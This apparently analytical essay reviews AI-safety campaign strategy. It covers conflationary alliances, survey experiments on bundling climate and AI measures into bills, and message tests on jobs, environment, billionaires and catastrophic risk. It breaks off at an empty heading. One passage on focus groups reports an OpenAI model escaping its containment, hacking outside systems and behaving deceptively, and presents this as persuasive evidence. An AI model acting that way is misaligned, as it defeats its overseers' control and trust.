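Some alliances hold together because their members haven't noticed that they disagree. Critch (2023) coined the term "conflationary alliance" for them in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Between 2008 and 2018 Critch, an AI safety researcher, asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". They described 17 different things, including introspection, a sense of purpose, being awake, and knowing where one's body is. Most were surprised by the others' answers. Yet almost all of them valued whatever they had in mind, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

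An alliance like this is large because its central word is vague. Asking for a definition threatens to split it into factions, so the alliances that last tend to be the ones that resist defining the word. This argument doesn't depend on Critch's interviews, which are weak evidence because Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. One reviewer on LessWrong marked the post down for its methods but still found the idea valuable.

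*Conflationary Alliances*, Critch's later introduction to the idea, suggests that "safety" and "alignment" might work in the same way. People on both sides of the AI debate had already complained about the word "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to warn of extinction from AI, said in Semafor's 2024 article *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly need different names. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, has the opposite worry. *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that people concerned with present harms should reject the label because it could lend support to an industry built on taking people's data.

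"Human control" can also mean different things to the groups that endorse it. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's statement of principles, include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI. A union might take the phrase to mean that a manager, not a program, decides who gets fired. Pause AI would more likely mean that nobody builds a system people cannot switch off. Both can sign in good faith, but a senator who only secured the rule on firing would keep a promise to the union without addressing Pause AI's concern.

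Supporters of broad coalitions can reply that allies need to share a demand, but not their reasons for it. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, like Tran, proposes concentrated power as the common ground. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that the climate movement's very different groups hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such shared goal yet, and Rogers wonders whether they could agree on one. PauseAI US sets a stricter condition, welcoming people with any worry about AI provided they agree with its proposed solutions.

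Critch accepts such alliances provided their builders openly acknowledge that members mean different things. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, tried something close to this in February 2026 when planning a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with AI's current harms. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, he observed that most people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and its own demands, which centred on slowing the development of frontier models.

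## Whether adding measures to a bill adds supporters

PauseAI UK could march with Pull the Plug and keep its own demands, because marchers don't have to endorse every placard. Combining demands in a bill is harder, because a measure that pleases one group is also put to everyone who dislikes it.

### Best part or worst part

Suppose 75 per cent of voters like a rule that AI developers must be able to shut their models down, and 55 per cent like a retraining fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose also that voters who like the rule are no more or less likely than other voters to like the fund. Then about 41 per cent like both measures (0.75 × 0.55), 34 per cent like only the rule, 14 per cent like only the fund, and 11 per cent like neither.

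A bill containing both measures could be more popular than the rule alone, which 75 per cent support, or it could fall short of a majority. If people back any bill that contains a measure they like, 89 per cent will back this one. If they reject any bill that contains a measure they dislike, only 41 per cent will back it. The result depends on the 48 per cent who like one measure and dislike the other. About 71 per cent of them would have to say yes for the bill to match the rule's support, but fewer than one in five would be enough for a bare majority.

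Adding the fund to the rule therefore puts more supporters at risk than it could win, whether or not opinions on the two measures are independent. With 75 percent of people supporting the rule and 55 percent supporting the fund, those who like only the rule outnumber those who like only the fund by 20 points. The same is true whenever a campaign adds a less popular measure to a more popular one. An unpopular rule bundled with a popular fund could gain more supporters than it could lose.

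Independence does affect how many new supporters are available. Measures often appeal to the same people, and in the extreme case, where everyone who likes the fund already likes the rule, the package has nobody new to win. Its support can at best match the rule's 75 per cent, and it could drop to 55. A useful addition is therefore one that is popular among people who dislike the rule, whatever its overall popularity.

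Adding parts to a bill widens the gap between the share of voters who like at least one part and the share who like all of them. If a bill has six parts, and 75 per cent of voters like each one independently of the others, almost everyone likes something in it but only 18 per cent like all of it. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act sets about six conditions.

People may also back a bill only when they like most of its measures. A bill can then lose even though a majority supports each measure. Suppose five voters consider a bill with three measures: the shutdown rule, the fund and a cap on electricity bills. One voter likes only the rule, one only the fund, one only the cap, and two like all three. Each measure has three supporters, but three voters dislike two of the three measures, so the bill loses by three to two.

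This arithmetic doesn't show how people actually treat a bill they like only in part. The best evidence on that comes from climate policy, where two American experiments had different results.

### A forced choice between climate packages

In a conjoint experiment that advocates of bundling often cite, Bergquist and colleagues showed each of 2,476 respondents three pairs of climate packages and asked which package in each pair they preferred. A package could include a social programme, an economic programme and a carbon tax, and it always listed a rise in the household's monthly energy bill, a level of government spending and the bill's sponsors. There were 1,440 possible combinations. The effects below, estimated from 14,856 packages, are average marginal component effects, which compare including a measure with including nothing in its place, averaged over the packages' other features.

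| Added measure | Change in how often people chose the package (percentage points) | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
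| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |

Every addition increased support on average, so people do not simply reject a package because of its worst part. As advocates of bundling had hoped, health insurance and free college increased support more among Black and Hispanic respondents than among white ones, and most of the social programmes increased support most among people on low incomes.

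Higher costs had the opposite effect, and a larger one. People chose a package 12 points less often when it raised monthly energy bills by $35 rather than $10, and 21 points less often when it raised them by $55, the largest effect in the experiment. They chose a package 9 points less often when it involved $500 billion a year in government spending rather than $100 billion. Republicans and Democrats reacted to household costs in much the same way.

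The survey varied costs and measures separately, so a respondent could see a job guarantee in a package that cost the government only $100 billion a year. The 12-point gain is therefore the effect of adding a job guarantee at no extra expense. In a real bill, the guarantee would add to the cost. If it raised annual spending from $100 billion to $500 billion, and the effects of the guarantee and the higher spending added together, the gain would shrink to 3 points.

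In a second experiment with the same participants, Bergquist and colleagues varied the climate measures. Including a promise to shut coal plants by 2030 made Democrats choose a package 9 percentage points more often and Republicans about 9 points less often. Opposing effects like these can cancel out in the overall figure, so a campaigner who looked only at that figure could miss the partisan split.

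The researchers weighted their respondents to match the country by race, age and gender, but not by party, and their statistics rest on about 6,240 judgements by Democrats and 3,920 by Republicans. An addition that Democrats strongly support and Republicans only tolerate will therefore look better than it would in an evenly divided sample.

### Packages rated against the same policy alone

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) used a simpler design in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In late summer 2021 they recruited 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone rated four climate policies: a carbon tax with the revenue returned in monthly cheques, federal research funding, a tax incentive for clean energy at home or at work, and a requirement that 80 per cent of electricity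 be carbon-free by 2030.

The control group rated these policies alone. Each of the other groups rated them with one extra measure attached:

- **Social justice:** a commission to monitor effects on marginalised communities, a similar one for women and racial minorities, or a quota of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by them.
- **Economic redistribution:** higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or unionised clean-energy jobs.
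- **Infrastructure:** better roads, bridges and railways.
- **Pausing regulation:** a halt to new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Respondents answered on a four-point scale from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly support" (1). The liberal and conservative columns below exclude people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| What people rated | Change in average support, everyone | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
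|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy alone | (baseline) | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With a pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

No addition raised support. One step on the scale is a third of a point, so the fall of 0.05 is equivalent to about one person in seven moving down a step, and the fall of 0.08 to about one in four. The losses were similar for all four climate policies, and they remained when the researchers included only registered voters or looked only at whether people were for or against.

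The pause on EPA rules is the most instructive case because it was meant to win over conservatives and failed. Conservatives rated the package much as they rated climate policy alone, and the "somewhat conservative" rated it lower. The gap between the two sides halved, but only because liberals' support dropped by about 0.12. Judging the bundle by how far it narrowed issue polarisation would therefore make it look like a success.

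The social justice measures had the opposite effect, losing conservative supporters without gaining liberal ones. The gap widened from 0.27 to 0.35, but the evidence for this is suggestive (p = 0.08) because each cell had only about 100 to 130 people. Only the change for the EPA pause is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The infrastructure result counts against the idea that people accept a package for its best part. Large majorities of both parties tell pollsters they want better roads and bridges, yet adding them to climate policy did not increase support for it. This fits the worst-part rule, under which a popular addition can't remove people's objections to the rest of a package, though an unpopular one can add to them. Marshall and colleagues suggest the cause is negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad features more heavily than good ones. They couldn't check this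 directly because they did not ask people about the added measures separately and had to rely on national polls.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Whether added measures appear to win supporters depends partly on how a survey asks the question. Bergquist's team made respondents choose between two climate packages. A conservative who opposes all climate legislation may well pick the one that includes affordable housing as the less bad option. This counts as a gain for housing, even though that person would vote against either bill. On Marshall's scale, the same person can mark "strongly oppose" with or without the housing.

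So the forced choice is the better guide when rival versions of a bill compete. Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules sometimes face that situation, for instance when Congress is going to legislate anyway and the dispute is over what the bill will contain. More often the alternative to their bill is no bill, and then the rating is the better guide.

The added measures also differed. The 2021 experiment left out a job guarantee and affordable housing, the two most successful additions in 2019, and the 2019 experiment had nothing like the commissions and quotas that put conservatives off in 2021. The main overlap is public health insurance and union jobs. Marshall and colleagues averaged these with cash payments and a tax increase, so a loss from one measure could have hidden a gain from another.

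Respondents in 2019 also saw each package's costs and sponsors. Those in 2021 saw neither, because the researchers were interested in content and wanted no explicit party cues. But a respondent who reads "monthly cash payment" with no price will probably assume that it is expensive and that Democrats proposed it. In this respect, the 2021 experiment is closer to how most people encounter a bill, in a headline or a single poll question, while the 2019 experiment is closer to an ideal debate in which everyone has read the summary.

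The disagreement over economic measures may also be smaller than it looks. The estimate of 0.00 for redistribution has a standard error of 0.02, so the data are compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.04, or roughly one person in eight moving up a step. Marshall and colleagues say that this kind of bundle needs more study. Taking the two together, I think help with jobs and incomes probably doesn't reduce support for a package and may increase it, while measures that people associate strongly with one political camp reduce support in the other.

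### Average effects and majorities

A measure can show a clear gain in a conjoint experiment even if most people don't want it. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an average effect can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even when every respondent answers rationally. This can happen because the average depends on both how many people favour a measure and how strongly they favour it.

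*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai 2020) sets out a five-voter example about the sex and party of election candidates. The same numbers work for a shutdown rule and a retraining fund. Three voters care mainly about having the rule and would slightly rather not have the fund. They rank the rule alone first, then the rule with the fund, then neither, then the fund alone. The other two care mainly about having the fund and would rather not have the rule. They rank the fund alone first, then the rule with the fund, then neither, then the rule alone.

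Now let every package face every other, with all five people voting each time:

| Package | Votes won, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Rule with fund | 10 |
| Rule alone | 9 |
| Fund alone | 6 |
| Neither | 5 |

Packages with the fund get 16 votes and packages without it get 14, so the fund's average effect is a gain of nearly 7 points. That is about the same as the gain for health insurance or retraining in the 2019 climate experiment. Yet three of the five voters would rather have nothing than the fund alone, and the same three prefer the rule without the fund, so the rule alone beats the bundle three to two in a direct vote.

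Defenders of the method accept this. According to Imai, the two sides agree on what the average effect is but disagree on whether it is useful. The defenders read it as the average change in a candidate's share of the vote, which is reasonable to want to know about an election. A campaigner deciding whether to add a fund to a bill has the narrower question of whether that bill would still have a majority against a specific alternative. The average effect doesn't settle that, because it also counts contests between packages that no legislature would consider.

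Imai warns against drawing all combinations of measures with equal probability unless the researcher can justify it. These probabilities matter when a measure's appeal depends on what else is in the package, as it usually does in bundles. For example, people may find a data center moratorium sensible when it is paired with a shutdown rule but reckless when it is paired with a promise of cheaper electricity.

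This doesn't make the 2019 results wrong. Gains of 10 to 12 points with no clear loss among Republicans are hard to get without fairly broad approval. But the smaller gains, especially those that came with Republican losses, could occur even if most people preferred the climate policy by itself.

### Paying people back for what a policy costs them

Bundling succeeds most clearly when the original policy takes something away from voters. *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) surveyed 9,115 people in Germany and the United States about policies to reduce meat eating and the use of fossil-fuel cars. Everyone first chose between single-measure proposals. About a third then chose between packages of four measures: subsidies for low-emission products, standards for producers, taxes on meat or fuel, and restrictions on consumers, such as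 days without cars in city centres.

In Germany, people chose a package with a high fuel tax 59 per cent of the time when it also had generous subsidies for cleaner transport, much stricter standards for car makers and no driving restrictions. They chose it 30 per cent of the time when it had no compensating measures. People disliked the tax in both cases, but they were more willing to accept it in return for other measures.

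Fesenfeld also compared the same measure alone and inside a package. A large tax rise lowered the chance that Americans would choose a proposal by 27 points when it stood alone, and by 18 points when it was one of four measures. For Germans the figures were 15 and 9. Popular measures also had less effect inside a package, and their effect shrank more than that of unpopular ones. Fesenfeld's explanation is that people who face a complicated package save effort by looking at the part that might hurt them. This suggests that people could overlook a shutdown rule in a long AI bill but still notice a new tax in it. Journalists and opponents would reinforce this, since, as Fesenfeld points out, they can pick out one clause and ignore the rest.

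These packages joined measures with a common purpose. They did not join different causes, and Fesenfeld leaves such cross-issue bills to later research.

Newer research from Canada tests compensation where support for climate policy is harder to win. In *Affective Climate Polarization and Public Support for Just Transition Policy Bundles*, Egler, Rhodes and Huddart (2025) surveyed 3,400 people outside the big cities of the four western provinces, which produce nearly all of the country's oil and gas. Respondents rated carbon taxes and clean-energy mandates, alone and with one of five forms of help for affected people, such as free training, energy rebates or better public transport between towns.

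The supports raised approval of carbon taxes on consumers and on industry. Results were mixed for the mandates, which require companies to adopt cleaner technology or a share of electricity to come from renewable sources. The team also asked how warmly people felt towards supporters of renewable energy and supporters of fossil fuels. Adding a support hardly changed the views of people who liked one camp and strongly disliked the other, and some of them reacted against it. People with weaker or mixed feelings changed their views most.

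Catastrophic-risk rules look more like the mandates than like a fuel tax, because their costs fall on a few companies and leave little to compensate voters for. This makes it hard to apply the climate results to AI. Climate campaigners add a rebate because the carbon tax is unpopular, whereas the shutdown rule in the opening example began with 75 per cent support.

None of these experiments tests whether adding measures on jobs or electricity bills raises salience, which advocates of bundling could give as a reason for adding them. Respondents chose or rated packages they were shown. The experiments did not measure whether a worker who liked the retraining fund would then phone a senator about the bill, or would still insist on the shutdown rule if the senator offered the fund without it.

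If, as the Canadian finding suggests, most people have not yet come to like or loathe the camps in the argument over AI, adding measures to a bill may win over more of them now than it would after some years of partisan fighting. But opponents could sway them too.

### An experiment on AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, applied the conjoint method to AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

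Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, about four times the difference that either of the other two choices made. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest of any country, while in China it fell just short of statistical significance. Americans also preferred rules set by government to rules set by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People also rated each proposal, so the result doesn't depend on a forced choice. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

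The experiment included no jobs or environmental measure, so it cannot settle whether either would increase support for a safety rule. To test this, a researcher would have to show some people a shutdown duty alone and others the same duty with a retraining fund or limits on data centers, and let them reject whatever they saw.

A side result of Lundgren and Tallberg's study bears on bundling. They placed people on a left-right scale using their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. Across the seven countries, this position predicted neither whether people wanted AI regulated nor which kind of regulation they preferred. Their views on regulation instead varied with how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and how much they expected it to affect them.

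The gap between American liberals and conservatives on climate policy was 0.27 before any other measures were added. If the gap on AI regulation is much smaller, a redistribution clause would introduce the disagreement that the issue has so far avoided. But the pooled figures could hide a wider split among Americans, and people who see the clause as help for laid-off workers may not consider it redistribution.

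In these proposals, "safety" meant protection from AI's harms in offices, police stations and wars. Respondents did not have to consider an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes its developer's control, so their answers don't show whether someone who wants protection from an unfair algorithm at work also wants rules to prevent those dangers.

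## Which concerns move people, and whether they carry over to catastrophic risk

Message tests vary what people hear about an issue, whereas policy experiments vary what a bill contains. Campaigners who lead with jobs or data centers rely heavily on message tests. Most message tests on AI come from organisations that want stronger rules or advise people who do. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it may affect which messages the researchers tried and how much care they put into the ones they expected to do worse.

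### Jobs

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, so a typical respondent saw every message about three times. A message scored around zero if people chose it as the most compelling as often as the least compelling.

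Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six.

People who rate messages one at a time tend to mark most of them near the top of the scale. A forced choice prevents that, but it only ranks the messages. All 18 could be persuasive, or none of them, and they would still be ranked from first to last. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read nothing, and they did not measure whether any message changed support for a policy. The test is good evidence that Americans find talk of layoffs more compelling than talk of extinction, but not that talk of layoffs increases support for a shutdown duty.

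Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One mental health message, in which a chatbot therapist makes its user doubt what is real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. The other two came out near zero. Trippenbach and colleagues think the choice of theme matters more than the wording, but they ask for more testing.

Their focus groups found a bigger problem for a campaign about jobs. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who sees the problem that way will look for training rather than contact a senator. The researchers had reason to want a different result, because they start from the view that AI rules need a mobilised public. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the underlying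 five-country survey, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

A message can try to supply the missing link by naming a political remedy. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports how one such message performed. Stone wrote the report for Diffusion, a research group that ran the survey with CPS Insights. YouGov collected answers from 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025. Respondents listened to recordings of five messages while moving a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive each one was from moment to moment. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating.

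The message about workers opened with a patriotic appeal, followed by an accusation that global corporations want to replace British workers and send the profits overseas, and a demand for workers and unions to have a say. It earned a considered rating of 72.2, behind a message about copyright (75.4) and about level with one about an independent AI regulator (72.7). So the most persuasive message in Britain, the one about copyright, was unrelated to the three concerns that American bundlers usually attach to AI safety.

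The workers message also had a political drawback. In Diffusion's April 2026 focus groups, participants liked its substance, but many professionals disliked its patriotic opening. Five of the nine participants in one session rejected the opening, and a participant in another warned that Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, would use the same appeal "and use better". An employment lawyer suggested dropping the flag and listing people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. A jobs message has to portray workers in some way, and listeners may take that portrayal as a sign of party allegiance.

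### The environment

Trippenbach and colleagues did not write an environmental message for the American test, so campaigners can't use it to judge whether layoffs are a better subject than electricity or water.

An online experiment led by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa comes closer to showing that an environmental message can change people's views on policy. Participants received positive or negative messages about AI and energy use. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. Positive messages increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology and interest in buying AI-enabled appliances. It hardly mattered whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Brodeur is an academic who acknowledges a research grant, so there is less reason to suspect advocacy than with most tests in this field.

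But opinion in that experiment moved in both directions, depending on whether people heard the positive or negative side of the energy story. An AI company with an advertising budget can promote the positive side. The experiment was also about energy, and someone who wants rules on AI's electricity use may have no view on whether a company should test its models for weapons knowledge.

In its funding request on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, Social Change Lab proposed to show random groups of people different AI harms, then measure whether they said they would act and whether they did something tangible, such as signing a petition. This design is more useful to campaigners than asking which message sounds most compelling. Campaigners who cite the resulting 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults say that environmental harms made people most willing to act and human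 extinction least. They put job losses at 58 and extinction at 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100.

Those figures are secondhand, and an index score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Without the underlying rates, a large gap in scores could reflect a small difference in behaviour. If the order is right, it fits the fact that a county meeting can stop a data center but no local body can vote to prevent a catastrophe. It would also mean that the harm people name first as a worry is not the one they are most ready to act on.

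Social Change Lab had a view before it ran the trial. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of the lab wrote that protests against particular AI harms had not yet united as climate campaigns had, and offered the lab's research as a guide for a future AI safety movement. In its Manifund request, the lab promises usable evidence for AI safety campaigners and their funders, and lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. But it plans to publish in academic journals, where reviewers can check the analysis.

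Trippenbach and colleagues' survey also suggests who might respond to an environmental appeal. They sorted people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, and picked out two that seemed easiest to mobilise. One of these, the World Guardians, would amount to about 31 million people across the five countries. Its members worry about climate change more than average and are inclined to add AI's existential risks to the dangers they already fear. They vote and sign petitions, and 60 per cent of them think there is too little AI regulation, the highest share of any group.

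They are also better off than average and socially progressive, so an environmental message would mostly reach progressives who are already receptive to AI rules. That would help a campaign gather more petition signatures but do little to win over Republican senators.

### Corruption and the power of billionaires

Neither Diffusion nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested a message about lobbying or campaign donations. The closest theme in the American test was inequality, and respondents picked its messages as the least compelling more often than as the most compelling. The theme appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

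British evidence looks more encouraging for an anti-billionaire campaign. Diffusion asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall 63.5 per cent chose the first and 27.1 per cent the second. The answers by voting intention were:

| Answer | Green | Labour | Reform UK | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
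| Curb billionaires' power | 90% | 62% | 55% | 47% |
| Back business and engineers | 6% | 31% | 34% | 49% |
| Undecided | 4% | 7% | 11% | 4% |

Stone concludes that presenting AI regulation as a check on billionaire tech power is the only frame in the survey that appeals to both the Greens and Reform. Majorities of both the populist left and the populist right chose it, which is unusual. But the question was about billionaires and business, not whether AI companies should test their models. Stone also did not compare support for AI rules between people who had heard the billionaire argument and people who had not.

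The same survey gives a reason to doubt that AI rules need this help. Diffusion asked whether government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems or should trust companies to manage safety voluntarily, and 78 per cent chose the government powers while 10 per cent chose the companies. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the comparison with 63.5 per cent is rough. Still, a campaigner who shifts the argument from halting risky systems to billionaires may be choosing a less popular cause.

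Stone answers that the billionaire frame works best on people who already agree. Stone advises British politicians to lead with a positive account of British control and save "US tech billionaires" for turning soft agreement into active support. The response to the copyright message, which named American firms led by billionaires, is some evidence for this. When the recording reached the words "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average slider score rose 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest rise for any message.

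Stone infers from the five recordings that naming an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy is the strongest predictor of a message's success. Five recordings are weak evidence for this, especially because they also differed in subject. The copyright recording may have done best because people think artists should be paid.

Before asking about policy a second time, Diffusion randomly assigned respondents to a version of the issue that stressed dependence on the United States, one that stressed competition with China, or a neutral one. Stressing dependence on the United States raised support for regulation by 10 points, while stressing competition with China raised it by 2. American campaigners cannot use the dependence frame because the companies in question are American.

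An anti-corruption message could also leave people feeling that nothing can be done. Stone cites Bauhr and Grimes, who analysed more than 70 countries and found that exposing a problem without offering a remedy leads to resignation. In Diffusion's focus groups, Stone judged that 9 of the 48 participants had given up on institutions acting on AI, 13 believed action was possible and worth demanding, and 26 expressed both feelings. Stone coded the transcripts alone, with an AI model as a cross-check, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, if a campaign tells voters that the industry has bought their government and then asks them to trust that government with an off switch, it needs to explain why the regulator would not be bought too.

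WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) shows how a campaign can use the frame without changing its policy demands much. The petition asks the European Union to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them, and to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. Only one of its six demands, that AI serve human flourishing rather than investors' profit, takes up the theme of the title. Even if a petition like this were well supported, an official would have to guess which part people had signed for.

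The best-controlled American message experiments were about unfairness. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. Researchers randomly assigned each person either to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to questions about their understanding of AI and support for policies to prevent harm. Comparing the message readers with the group that read nothing shows whether a message changed people's minds, which a ranking of messages can't show.

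Every message in those surveys was about bias in AI, however, so they don't compare concerns about jobs, the environment and corruption, and they provide no evidence about catastrophic risk. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, beginning before ChatGPT's release. FrameWorks studies how to communicate about social issues, and an advisory group that included its project partners helped choose what to test. In its summary of the findings, FrameWorks recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. That advice is hard to apply to a message about human extinction, though a campaigner can present a shutdown duty as a design requirement.

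### Catastrophe on its own terms

Existential risk ranked last among the messages Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but a message about another catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well and ranked behind only jobs and children. It appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers think worry about global security in October 2025 may have raised its score. California's SB 53 covers AI help with such weapons, so a campaign for that kind of law already has a message that outranked inequality and appeals to the right.

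In Britain, a message about keeping AI under human control and building safeguards against runaway risks had the weakest moment-by-moment scores. It scored 53.9 after ten seconds, when the others were above 61, and ended at 66.1. Some focus group participants rejected the idea outright. One called it scaremongering and compared it to the fuss over Y2K, and another said you could just pull the plug out.

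Listeners liked it more once they had time to think. The people Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, who are very worried about AI and make up about a fifth of the public, gave it a considered rating of 77, compared with 79 for the workers message and 61 for a message about innovation and growth. Stone considers the slow start a serious drawback, because political messages rarely get a second hearing. That is true of a leaflet or an advertisement, but less so of a long interview or a conversation with a constituent, where the speaker has time to answer the remark about the plug.

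The regulator message called for an independent body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, which is close to a catastrophic-risk rule. It presented this as a way to keep the country's digital infrastructure safe, and mentioned neither extinction nor layoffs. As the recording reached the proposal, all six of Diffusion's groups moved their sliders up by 11 to 18 points in 12 seconds, and the gap between the warmest and coolest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. By the end, every group that Stone reports was within a point of 72. A plain description of the rule therefore united the audience better than the workers message did, though this was a single recording, tested without an opposing argument.

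### Whether worry spreads from one danger to another

Campaigners who attract people through other concerns, which John Sherman calls "side roads", need those people to end up supporting AI safety policy. A worker or neighbour might come to fear catastrophe as well, or might support a safety rule without that fear because it sounds sensible. The best evidence on both possibilities comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women used a dial to register their reactions to recorded arguments as they played.

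In the July round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes:

- Energy Department testing of AI systems for risks
- reports from AI companies when something worrying happens
- a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

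Most of these are catastrophic-risk rules or close to them, so campaigns may not need to make people fear extinction to win approval for them. This supports the case for bundling, since a parent who dislikes chatbots could back the kill switch. But it supports the case against bundling about as much, because a campaign gains little from attaching a retraining fund to the kill switch if people already like the kill switch for its own sake.

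Fear of catastrophe was harder to produce. Engagious had expected that addressing people's present worries first, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, would earn enough trust to introduce larger dangers. The July script did this and then quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even after hearing about jobs first.

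In the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that conservatives had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious describes the effect as sizable.

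This result changes the case for indirect arguments that start from present worries. Those worries gave people a reason to listen, but an incident was needed to convince them of the larger danger. The result also fits the psychological explanation in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper better than their own conclusion does. They argue that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and that existential risk has no examples. If so, actual incidents could make the direct argument persuasive without any appeal to worries about jobs.

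But the incident was not the only thing Engagious changed between rounds. In the August script, it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed. Focus groups are also small, and their members hear one another's reactions. Engagious wrote the opposing script too, which promised miracles in health and food production and impressed nobody. An AI company would have written a better one, perhaps about China, since some conservative men raised that worry themselves, though most of those men said they would support a binding international agreement.

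Engagious, a message-testing firm, does not name a client. Its stated main finding is that a compelling narrative for safety guardrails exists, which is what a client who favours guardrails would hope to hear. Some details are less favourable to guardrails, and so more believable. Conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

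### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether stories of existential risk from AI reduce concern about its current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these stories made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This result matters for broad coalitions because unions and civil rights groups may worry that if safety groups talk about extinction, the public could lose interest in layoffs and biased hiring software.

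That counts against the fear as it applies to individual opinion, but it doesn't cover institutions, where attention is scarcer. A legislative committee has only so many hearing days, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI may have less left for research on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

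Hoes and Gilardi's result also limits what can be concluded from existential risk ranking last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message, but people in the experiments engaged with it at least enough to become more worried. This is compatible with the ranking, because a message can raise concern and still be less compelling than one about jobs. The side-roads strategy depends on the reverse effect, that messages about jobs make people more worried about catastrophe, which the experiments did not test.

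### From one law to the next

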